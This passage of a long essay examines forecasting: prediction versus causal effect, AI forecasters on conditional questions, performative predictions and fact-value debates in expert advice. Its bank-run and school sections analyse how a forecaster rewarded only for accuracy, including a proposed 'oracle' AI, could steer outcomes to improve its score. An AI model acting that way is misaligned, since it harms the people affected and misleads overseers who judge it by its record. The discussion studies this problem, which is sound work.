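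Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that schools need individual scores. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and the researchers argue that choosing pupils by school and district would do as much good as choosing them by score. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, a causal claim that the accuracy figures can't support. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model and data on German jobseekers. An agency usually finds more of the people in greatest need by screening more people than by improving its predictions, unless the predictions are almost useless or almost perfect.

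Warnings can help when somebody acts on them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. It also cites a trial that gave employment caseworkers a tool recommending the programme with the largest estimated effect for each jobseeker. That tool addressed the causal question, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

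### The option nobody took

Wisconsin had pupils on both sides of a cutoff, but a national government usually makes a decision once, for everybody. If a forecaster predicts what will happen with a lockdown and what will happen without one, only the forecast for the option the government chooses can be checked against what happens. The causal effect is the difference between the two outcomes, so nobody can observe that either.

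On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published its Report 9 on the new coronavirus. The report projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public acted to slow the epidemic. The government introduced advisory restrictions the same day and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. COVID-19 went on to kill 230,000 people in the UK, according to the British Medical Association's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. The projection assumed that nobody would react, but people did. People are therefore mistaken when they treat the gap between the two figures as proof that the model was wrong, or as the number of lives that lockdown saved.

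The same difficulty arose in 2025, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry used modelling to estimate what an earlier lockdown would have done. The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, "modelling shows" that there would then have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48% of the deaths in the first wave. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that the figure came from Ferguson's team. It also reports that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, argue that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled historical fact.

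The figure of 23,000 deaths is an estimate, since no one can count the people who would have lived if the government had acted on 16 March. "Modelling shows" is too strong a phrase for it because it depends on a model's assumptions. One of the most important is how far people had already reduced their contacts during the week of advisory restrictions. The more they had done so voluntarily, the fewer deaths a legal order could have prevented. A model's success in reproducing the actual epidemic doesn't settle this, because two models can fit the same history equally well and still give different estimates of the effect an earlier order would have added.

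But the objection doesn't show that an earlier lockdown would have made no difference, which would also be a claim about something that didn't happen. While infections are multiplying, stopping them a week sooner means stopping them at a lower number. If they double every three and a half days, for example, a week's delay leaves four times as many. The claim that locking down earlier would have helped is therefore much better supported than the figure of 23,000. Elsewhere in the same summary, the inquiry was more careful, saying that with earlier restrictions the mandatory lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all".

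### Testing forecasts of cause and effect

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns AI systems, because they can answer thousands of hypothetical questions cheaply. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions about what will happen. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

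A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If it doesn't, a betting market has to refund the bets, which is a practical obstacle for proposals to let markets choose policies. Causal questions are harder. Alexander suggests answering them by combining many conditional forecasts. In the election example, the forecaster would give separate figures for a good and a bad economy on election day. The chance of a bad economy a year later would then be 70% or 20%, depending on the economy on election day but not on which party won, and the false effect would disappear. Ten yes-or-no background facts would require forecasts for 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but not for a machine. At least one company already does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

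This method works only if the forecaster chooses the right background facts. If the forecaster leaves out the state of the economy on election day, the false effect comes back. Including too many facts can also mislead. Suppose a new government raises employment by cutting taxes, and the forecaster compares only cases with the same tax rates. The comparison will then miss part of the government's real effect. Choosing the facts requires a view about what causes what, which the forecasts were supposed to provide.

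A computer game can supply the missing outcome. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations found cities, make discoveries and fight wars. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predict what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing and play on to see what happens in the altered world. In their pilots, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold.

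Lee and colleagues tested about 30 AI models on ordinary questions about the future of the game, and give fuller results for nine of them, all from 2025. On yes-or-no questions, where lower scores are better, the nine scored between 0.220 and 0.313. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. When the researchers told the models about a change, the forecasts of all nine moved closer on average to what happened in the altered world. In a separate check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, adding an empty condition to the question barely changed the score, from 0.169 to 0.165, while adding the real switch to a republic raised it to 0.360. They infer that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". The score of 0.360 also suggests that a model can respond strongly to an intervention and still misjudge the result.

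Lee and colleagues call these pilots demonstrations. They have not yet released the part of the test that would collect ordinary conditional forecasts across many games, so the test can't yet show whether a model confuses P(Y | X) with P(Y | do(X)), as the newspaper did in the election example. Luck also affects the scores, because each forecast is compared with a single run of the game. They propose replaying each position many times in future. Even then, skill at predicting a game with fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents might not carry over to elections or epidemics.

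Randomized trials provide a real-world test. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomized, and asked what effects the researchers would find. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

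The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that would be less than one point. Most of the effects were small, which makes small errors easier to achieve, so the comparison with simple guesses matters more:

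| Forecast | Median error (standard deviations) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| No effect every time | not given | 0.040 |

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

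This is the strongest evidence so far that a forecaster can build a record of predicting causal effects. It comes from a favourable selection of studies, though. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions but could match only a minority to usable results, and well-documented studies may be the easiest to predict. The study also doesn't compare the models with human experts on the same questions. Finally, a record of predicting trials is most informative about policies that researchers can test in trials, and they can't run a trial of a national lockdown or a change of government.

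The city could start a small record of this kind for its flood forecaster. The next time the city issues a flood warning, it could randomly choose which streets get a telephone call and which get a knock on the door, and have the forecaster predict beforehand how many households on each street will leave.

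## Can a forecast come true because people act on it?

If the city publishes the forecaster's prediction of how many households will leave, it may change how many do. Suppose that 80% of households leave when they expect clear roads, and that every 10 percentage points in the published forecast persuade another 5% of households to stay at home to avoid the traffic. A forecast of 80% would be correct if the forecaster kept it secret, but if the city publishes it, only 40% will leave.

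A forecast can come true because people act on it, and it can also fail for the same reason. Forecasts that change what they predict in this way are called performative predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each outcome. A video platform's prediction that a visitor will like a video is self-fulfilling, because the platform then displays the video prominently and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, the prediction is self-defeating if the service sends drivers there and the road becomes busy.

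### How a published forecast can still be correct

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, thought that people's reactions to forecasts made economic forecasting impossible. In 1928 he argued that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, which does not happen with forecasts of natural events. In a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the usual name to forecasts that come true because people act on them. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

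Two papers of 1954 showed that Morgenstern had gone too far. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which voters may join the likely winner or rally to the underdog. All three argued that a correct public forecast can exist if it allows in advance for people's reaction. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version of the argument, ŷ is the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *R*(ŷ) is the outcome that follows once people have heard it. The forecast is correct if

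ŷ = *R*(ŷ).

A value of ŷ that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. In the city, *R*(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ, so the fixed point is 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 53%. If the city publishes a forecast that 53% of households will leave, about 53% leave.

A fixed point always exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The gap *R*(ŷ) − ŷ can't be negative when the forecast is 0, because no outcome is below 0, and it can't be positive when the forecast is 1, because no outcome is above 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true.

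The proof doesn't show how to find that point, and forecasters rarely know how the public will react. A natural method is to publish the last outcome as the next forecast. Starting from 80%, the city's forecaster would see 40% of households leave, publish 40% next time and see 60% leave, then publish 60% and see 50% leave. Each error is half the one before, so the forecasts settle at 53%. If each 10-point increase in the forecast kept more than another 10% of households at home, the errors would grow instead.

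Reactions to forecasts often jump because people attach decisions to cutoffs, as Wisconsin did with its risk labels. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives an example in which no single forecast can be right. An event's chance is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. If the forecaster chooses at random between 50% and a figure just above it, the errors cancel out, and the forecasts pass any calibration test that can't distinguish the two figures. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always achieve this kind of calibration, however people respond, and that efficient algorithms can find the right forecasts from experience. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also allows for responses that jump when a system mixes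 several models at random.

So a forecaster can influence events and still be calibrated. But in Perdomo's example, the calibrated forecaster has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst available. A forecaster who always says 0% makes the event happen only 1% of the time and has a near-perfect error of 0.01. Anyone who inspected the calibrated forecaster's record would see that the forecasts matched how often the event happened, but not that they had influenced it.

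### Learning a pattern and steering people towards it

Much of the recent work on this problem uses a framework from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, whose first author also led the Wisconsin study. In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whichever model somebody chooses. In this framework they depend on the model. Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of cases that results when people act on the predictions of model θ, and let Risk(θ, *D*) be the model's average error on cases drawn from *D*. The framework then has three main definitions:

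- The *performative risk* of model θ is Risk(θ, *D*(θ)), its error on the cases that its own use produces.
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on those same cases: Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, *D*(θ)) for every alternative θ′.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the cases that it would itself produce: Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, *D*(θ′)).

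Retraining a model on the latest data stops changing it once the model is stable, meaning that retraining on the data that result from its use gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data people collect while using one never give them a reason to change it, even if a very different model would do better.

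An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how stable and optimal models can differ. Suppose that when a school forecasts a 50% chance of passing an exam for every pupil, half the pupils have a 70% chance and the other half a 30% chance. A higher forecast encourages pupils and teachers and a lower one discourages them, so each point above or below 50% raises or lowers a pupil's real chance by a quarter of a point. The table shows three possible forecasts for the stronger pupils. The figures for the weaker pupils are the mirror image.

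| Forecast for stronger pupils | Their real chance of passing | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (ignores its own influence) | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% (optimal) | 80% | 0.170 |

The model with the best score makes exaggerated forecasts. It gives the stronger pupils a 90% chance of passing when their actual chance is 80%, and the weaker pupils a 10% chance when theirs is 20%. It still scores best because the exaggeration makes the results more predictable. It gains this accuracy by harming the weaker pupils, whose chance of passing falls from 30% to 20%.

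Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into learning, which means predicting well under present conditions, and steering, which means changing conditions so that they become easier to predict. The 90% forecast would score 0.197 on pupils as they are under the stable model, worse than the stable model's 0.179. Steering then improves its score by 0.027, to 0.170. The Brier score alone doesn't show how much of a good result comes from learning and how much from steering.

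A forecaster's ability to steer people depends on how many of them act on its forecasts and what alternatives they have. *Performative Power* (2022) defines performative power as the ability of a firm that runs an algorithmic system, such as a content platform, to cause change in a population of participants. In its theoretical model, monopolies have the most power, personalized predictions increase it, and competition and outside options reduce it. Researchers can estimate it from sharp breaks in how a platform displays content, much as the Wisconsin study compared pupils on either side of a cutoff. The city's only official flood forecaster can't affect the river, but it would have a lot of this power over which households leave.

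### A forecaster that prefers a bank run

Steering becomes more dangerous when several different forecasts would all come true. Suppose that a bank fails with probability 0.2 if the published forecast of failure is below 0.5, and with probability 0.98 otherwise, because depositors panic. A forecaster who publishes 20% will be right, and so will one who publishes 98%. Their expected Brier scores are

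0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

and

0.98 × (1 − 0.98)² + 0.02 × (0 − 0.98)² ≈ 0.02.

A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy will therefore publish 98% and cause the run, even if it has no grudge against the bank and no money at stake. Among 1,000 such banks, forecasts of 98% would lead to 980 failures instead of 200, and the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, with a score eight times better.

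Comparing the forecaster with a rival who knows only the long-run average, usually a good test, may not expose it either. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 banks and publishes 98% for half of them and 20% for the rest. About 590 banks will fail. A rival who said 59% every time would score 0.24, while the forecaster would score 0.09 (lower is better). The forecaster would seem very good at telling weak banks from strong ones, although the banks were all alike until it published its forecasts.

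Brier's score rewards honesty only if a forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that a 1956 paper stated it explicitly. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues examined what happens when it doesn't hold. They were partly interested in "oracle" AI, a proposed system that would only answer questions and so might be safer than one that acts.

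They found that the forecast with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point. In their bank example, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09 (lower is better), so a forecaster limited to accurate forecasts would have no reason to prefer 90%. But their formula implies that a forecast of 100% raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and scores 0.054, so the forecast with the best expected score is inaccurate and also makes a run most likely.

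Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a correct one, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the outcome responds to the forecast. No rule can do this in general with three or more outcomes. The rules that work for two outcomes reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, as if an expert earned millions for precision near two-thirds and a few cents for precision near one-half. The forecaster may also still prefer one correct forecast to another. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that standard rules can reward manipulation, and proposes a class of rules that avoids it in a model that includes audits.

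A more promising remedy is to treat the last outcome as fixed at each training step and adjust the forecast to match it, so that the system gains nothing by changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to correct or nearly correct forecasts without giving the system a preference among them. The forecast it settles on then depends on its first forecast. In the example with 20% and 98%, a first forecast of 30% would lead to 20%, and a first forecast of 60% would lead to 98% and a wave of failures. The forecaster could therefore still cause a run by accident, though it would no longer aim for one.

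If depositors act on forecasts about their bank, a forecast that it will fail and a forecast that it will survive could each come true if published, so accuracy can't settle which one to publish. Somebody has to decide that it is better for the bank to survive, and a good forecasting record doesn't qualify a forecaster to make that choice. The record also helps create the problem. Few depositors read an unknown forecaster's predictions, so publishing them doesn't change the bank's chance of failure. But after a forecaster has spent ten years accurately predicting the fate of banks it couldn't influence, depositors may trust it enough to rush to withdraw their money when it warns of a failure, which can cause the bank to fail.

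### Medical models that do harm and still look accurate

Self-fulfilling forecasts can be harder to notice in medicine than in a bank run. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict which patients will live another six months and reserves the treatment for those with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients whom it would help.

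Invented figures show how this affects the model's measured accuracy. Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. If all receive radiotherapy, 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months, as do 70 of those with slow-growing tumours. Without treatment, 20 patients with fast-growing tumours survive, and still 70 with slow-growing ones. The usual measure of accuracy, also used in the Wisconsin study, is how often the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died, with ties counting half. This measure is 65% before the hospital uses the model and 75% afterwards. It rises because using the model leads to 20 more deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours, which widens the gap in survival between the groups.

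A calibration check would catch this at first, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% now survive. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent patients. It would then give these patients a 20% chance, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and 20% would survive. The model would now be stable, in the sense used by Perdomo and colleagues, and the hospital could not detect the harm from its new data.

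A hospital that monitors only accuracy might make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is helping patients. Suppose a model identifies one group of patients with a 30% chance of a heart attack and another with a 10% chance. Doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk to 15%. The two groups' risks are now much closer, so the ranking measure falls from 66% to 56%, even though the model has helped to prevent 15 heart attacks for every 100 high-risk patients.

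van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a surprising result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed no treatment decisions or it changed them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. In their setting, a model can't improve patients' survival without making some of its original predictions wrong. The setting is deliberately simple, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, so it doesn't show how often real hospitals make these mistakes. It does undermine the habit of judging a model's safety by its accuracy, which the paper also finds in American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI. The better test that it recommends is to give the model to some randomly chosen doctors and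 not to others, and then compare how their patients fare.

### Are predictions a form of power?

Carissa Véliz draws a much broader conclusion about forecasting. The one lesson she most wants readers of *Prophecy* to remember is that "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge", as quoted in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). *Beware the AI Prophets*, an October 2026 podcast from The Maybe, summarizes her view that a prediction is "a command disguised as a description".

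Véliz's clearest example, from *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, is a story about Louis XI of France. An astrologer at his court correctly predicted a lady's death, and the alarmed king planned to have him thrown from a window. But when Louis asked how long the astrologer would live, he replied that he would die three days before the king, and Louis spared him. Véliz puts technology executives' forecasts about their own products in the same category and treats them as marketing. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) explains that people who believe a product is inevitable will buy it, and their purchases make the forecast come true.

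The word "often" matters because many forecasts can't change what they predict. Véliz accepts that predicting rain doesn't affect whether it rains, and the same is true of the city's forecasts of tomorrow's river level. These forecasts can still have power over people. On the podcast, she says that someone who predicts rain may be suggesting that a friend skip a walk. A flood forecast can likewise lead everyone in a district to leave. But a household that leaves because the forecast is reliable is acting on good evidence, and describing this as obedience to a disguised command confuses believing a forecast with obeying it.

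The city's proposal to use forecasts for building fits her thesis better. A published forecast that a district will flood within thirty years might lead owners to sell and the council to stop repairing the district's flood walls. The district would then be more likely to flood, and the forecast would seem to have been right.

Useful warnings are a harder case for Véliz's thesis. She writes that social predictions tend to "bend reality toward them", but a warning succeeds when people prevent what it predicts. Doctors tell patients they are at high risk of a heart attack in the hope of preventing one, and Report 9 projected how many people would die if nobody reacted. Véliz does allow for predictions that backfire. Before their 1971 fight, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be no match for him, and she says this spurred Frazier on to win. But Ali was trying to intimidate Frazier.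 A warning can influence people just as strongly while giving them information they want and can use for their own purposes.

Véliz's most far-reaching claim is that when predictions about people become more accurate, it is because somebody is determining what they will do, just as a jailer can easily predict where a prisoner will be tomorrow. This is sometimes true, as the bank and the school show, but it is not true in general. The AI models that predicted the results of economic trials in Vivalt's study had no influence over the people in those trials. Tetlock's experts gave most of their forecasts to a researcher for scoring, and it is hard to believe that the foxes did better because they had more control over world politics.

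In a review for The Philosopher, Martin Cohen disputes Véliz's premise that statements about the future are never facts, arguing that tomorrow two plus two will still equal four and the sun will rise in the east. The sunrise is the better example, but the dispute matters less than either of them suggests, because a well-calibrated forecast gives people a good reason to act even if it isn't a fact. Cohen also points out that Véliz herself relies on statistical regularities, as when she notes that most books sell almost no copies.

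His most serious complaint is that Véliz's remedy amounts to opting out of society, which doesn't help conservationists or people trying to stop a war. That seems unfair to her wider position. A review on Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes a passage in which she argues for good laws. She also urges people to be more demanding citizens and to build the future they want, relying on "some causal relationships we have some understanding of". But anyone who relies on those relationships is predicting what an action will lead to, so her advice still requires forecasts.

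Other reviewers were kinder. Kirkus Reviews calls *Prophecy* sharp and engaging. A critic quoted by Book Marks found it a little disjointed but was convinced it should change how people think about prediction.

Véliz advises asking who is making a prediction, what evidence they have, and who stands to gain if people believe it. These questions work well for an executive with shares to sell, but they are less useful for the forecaster that prefers a bank run, which may have excellent data, a superb record and no goal except a high score. Véliz also writes that predictions can become self-fulfilling only if "we" believe them and act accordingly, but the people affected don't have to believe a forecast for it to come true. A borrower may think a bank's forecast of default is nonsense and still default because the forecast led the bank to charge a higher interest rate. The council would therefore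 also need to ask who will act on its forecaster's prediction, and how the outcome would change if the city published a different one.

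## Can a forecast say what ought to be done?

A forecast of whether a bank will fail does not establish whether it ought to survive. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume observed that writers on morality moved from statements about what is the case to claims about what people ought to do, without explaining the step. Philosophers usually conclude from this that facts alone never imply an "ought". An argument for an "ought" also needs a premise about what is good, right or worth having.

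People easily overlook that premise when everyone shares it. "There is an 80% chance that your street will flood tonight, so you should leave" depends on the premise that safety is worth a night in a school gym. Almost nobody disputes this, so the forecast feels like an instruction. But residents disagree about how much risk to accept for more housing on the water meadow. The councillor's third step, from knowing the consequences of each option to knowing which is best, leaves that disagreement out.

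The sociologist Max Weber applied the distinction to experts in "Science as a Vocation", a 1917 lecture in Munich. He said scientists can tell people how to reach a goal and what side effects they would have to accept, but not whether the goal is worth those side effects. Doctors, for example, may know how to keep a dying patient alive, but medicine doesn't show whether that life is still worth living. Weber also objected to professors who preached politics from the lectern, where their students couldn't answer back. A forecasting system that has been accurate for ten years has a similar advantage over a resident at a council meeting.

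A forecast can still give people a reason to change their goals. A council that wants 500 new homes by the river and no flood deaths may learn from a forecast that it can't have both. It then has to give up one of them, and the forecast doesn't determine which.

### The same forecast and opposite decisions

Suppose that the city owns a set of removable flood barriers. Putting them up has a cost *C*, because it closes the waterfront shops for a day, and it prevents a loss *L* if the river floods. If the chance of a flood is *p*, leaving the barriers in store means an expected loss of *p* × *L*. The council should therefore put them up if

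*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

The forecaster now gives a 15% chance of a flood. Two councillors accept that figure and agree that closing the shops costs 1 unit. They disagree about how large the loss from a flood would be, because the water would ruin an old public library that one of them treasures and the other hardly visits.

| Loss avoided | Threshold for acting | Expected loss at 15% without barriers | Better choice |
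|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.5 | Put up the barriers |
| 4 | 25% | 0.6 | Leave them in store |

Neither councillor has made a mistake about the river, and a better forecaster couldn't settle their argument.

The same calculation also shows what value judgment a threshold implies. A hospital that evacuates once the chance of flooding reaches 20% is treating the harm it would avoid as five times as bad as the evacuation. If it waits for 60%, it is treating the harm as only about 1.7 times as bad. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore judging how bad the harm is compared with evacuating, perhaps without noticing, and a perfect forecasting record is compatible with either judgment.

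The rule assumes that the barriers work. If they would prevent only half of a loss of 10, the threshold rises to 20%, and 15% is no longer enough. The rule also assumes that the council cares about average results. It applies the Bayes criterion, which Jeffrey (1956) describes in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* as choosing the action with the greatest expected value. He contrasts this with the minimax rule, which minimizes the worst possible loss. A council that followed minimax would put up the barriers every evening, even at 1%, because it could lose at most 1 with them but 4 or 10 without them. Jeffrey considers minimax extremely pessimistic as a general policy but grants that some situations may call for it. So people can disagree about how to decide even when they agree about every loss and probability.

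### Does the forecast itself contain values?

So far all the values have come from the council, and the 15% has seemed purely factual. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't easily keep values out of their own work. His argument was about the scientific method itself, not the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have human biases, since a defender of neutral science can reply that the choice comes before the science and the bias spoils it. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles.

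Jeffrey drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if accepting a hypothesis requires knowing how bad an error would be, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can't know every use that people will make of them. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be strong enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child. No single verdict would suit both the vet and the doctor, since the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. If scientists report only the probability that the batch is safe, the vet and the doctor can each apply their own threshold. The city's forecaster already reports probabilities, so at 15% a shopkeeper with a full cellar may move her stock while her upstairs neighbour goes to bed.

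Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that 15% is the right figure, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view. He also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis, and that it looked nothing like ordinary science, where physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

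A track record answers much of Rudner's objection. If the forecaster is well calibrated, residents don't have to trust its private judgement that 15% is right. They still need to decide whether the record is long enough to rely on, but they can judge for themselves how serious an error would be.

Most policy questions have no such record. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas shows how values can enter long before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave rats dioxin for two years, then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful cases as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy may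 leave people exposed to a poison. Industry sponsored one of the later readings, whose results helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

Douglas argues that scientists who face such choices should consider the consequences of being wrong, as the law expects drivers to. Reporting a probability doesn't seem to avoid the problem, since the probability depends on the count of tumours. Scientists could try to include the uncertainty in the final result, but they often can't measure it. Epidemiologists, for example, rely on death certificates that are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well.

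Under her argument, a forecaster may not adjust the final figure out of caution. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of a flood is 8% but reports 12%, because missing a flood would be worse than a false alarm. A council with a threshold of 10% would then put up its barriers when, by its own values, it shouldn't. The council had already allowed for the seriousness of a missed flood when it set the threshold, so the forecaster's adjustment would count the same concern twice. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel describes the general worry that scientists' values can take away options that other people might want, without their consent. Douglas insists that evidence and values are different, and that Hume's rule still holds.

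The best-developed defence of neutral advice is Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013). He argues that in a democracy legitimate institutions, not a handful of experts, should set collective goals, and that scientists can avoid value judgements by weakening what they report. They can give results for both a strict and a generous reading of the rat slides, or state the assumption on which a result depends. With enough hedging, he says, a finding can be as certain as the fact that coal burns. Betz points to the United Nations climate panel's guidance for its reports, which matches the precision of a finding to the state of knowledge, from a full probability distribution down to an admission that a process is poorly understood.

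Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, reply that findings that certain would often be useless. To be virtually sure about warming over the next century, scientists might have to give a range from −5°C to 15°C, which no government could plan around. It is also not obvious when to stop adding alternatives. According to *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023), interested parties with enough money can nearly always find a qualified expert to defend a different method or explanation. Someone has to decide which alternatives belong in the range, and that decision depends partly on how harmful it would be to leave one out.

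Betz asks for more certainty than he needs. Reporting both a strict and a generous count of tumours would show regulators how much the finding depended on how the tumours were counted, even if it remained less certain than "coal burns". Ward and Creel also defend hedging, but on different grounds. They argue that a state should justify its policies with claims that citizens can assess by shared standards, and that hedging can stop a claim from depending on standards that many citizens reject.

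Philosophers still disagree about who won the original exchange. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey, while Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, holds that advisers can't avoid value judgements in practice. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* concludes that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable in cases where choices of method add little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the figures. The city's nightly forecast meets the first condition well, since everyone can see whether the river floods and the forecaster has a long record, but an estimate of the cancer risk from dioxin doesn't meet it. Reporting probabilities therefore works better for forecasts that people can already check than for those where they depend most on the expert's judgement.

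### Choosing what to predict

Even a neutral probability is the probability of a particular outcome, and someone has to choose that outcome. Suppose the city can afford one new flood wall and asks its forecaster to rank two districts by how badly a flood would affect them.

| | Riverside villas | Apartment blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood each year | 2% | 2% |
| Damage in a flood | $20 million | $8 million |
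| People who would lose their homes | 250 | 900 |

The villas rank first if the forecaster predicts damage, with an expected loss of $400,000 a year against $160,000 for the apartments, but the apartments rank first if it predicts how many people will lose their homes, with an average of 18 a year against 5 for the villas. Both rankings are accurate. If a council automatically builds the wall for whichever district ranks first, its policy depends on which quantity is ranked, and it may have left that choice to a technician. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) likewise argues that choosing an objective for any mathematical optimization is a value judgement, however rigorous the calculation that follows.

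Governments and companies make such choices about individual people too. Wang and colleagues, whose work on tutoring and asthma concerned the gap between prediction and cause, also studied how these systems choose their targets. They read 387 news reports, academic papers and other documents, found 47 possible examples of machine learning that predicts people's futures in order to make decisions about them, and examined eight closely. In each case they distinguished the construct, meaning what the institution cares about, from the target, meaning what the system predicts. Wang and colleagues give these pairs, among others:

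| System | Real aim | What it predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Judging risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, or what bail to set |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Finding mistreated children | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
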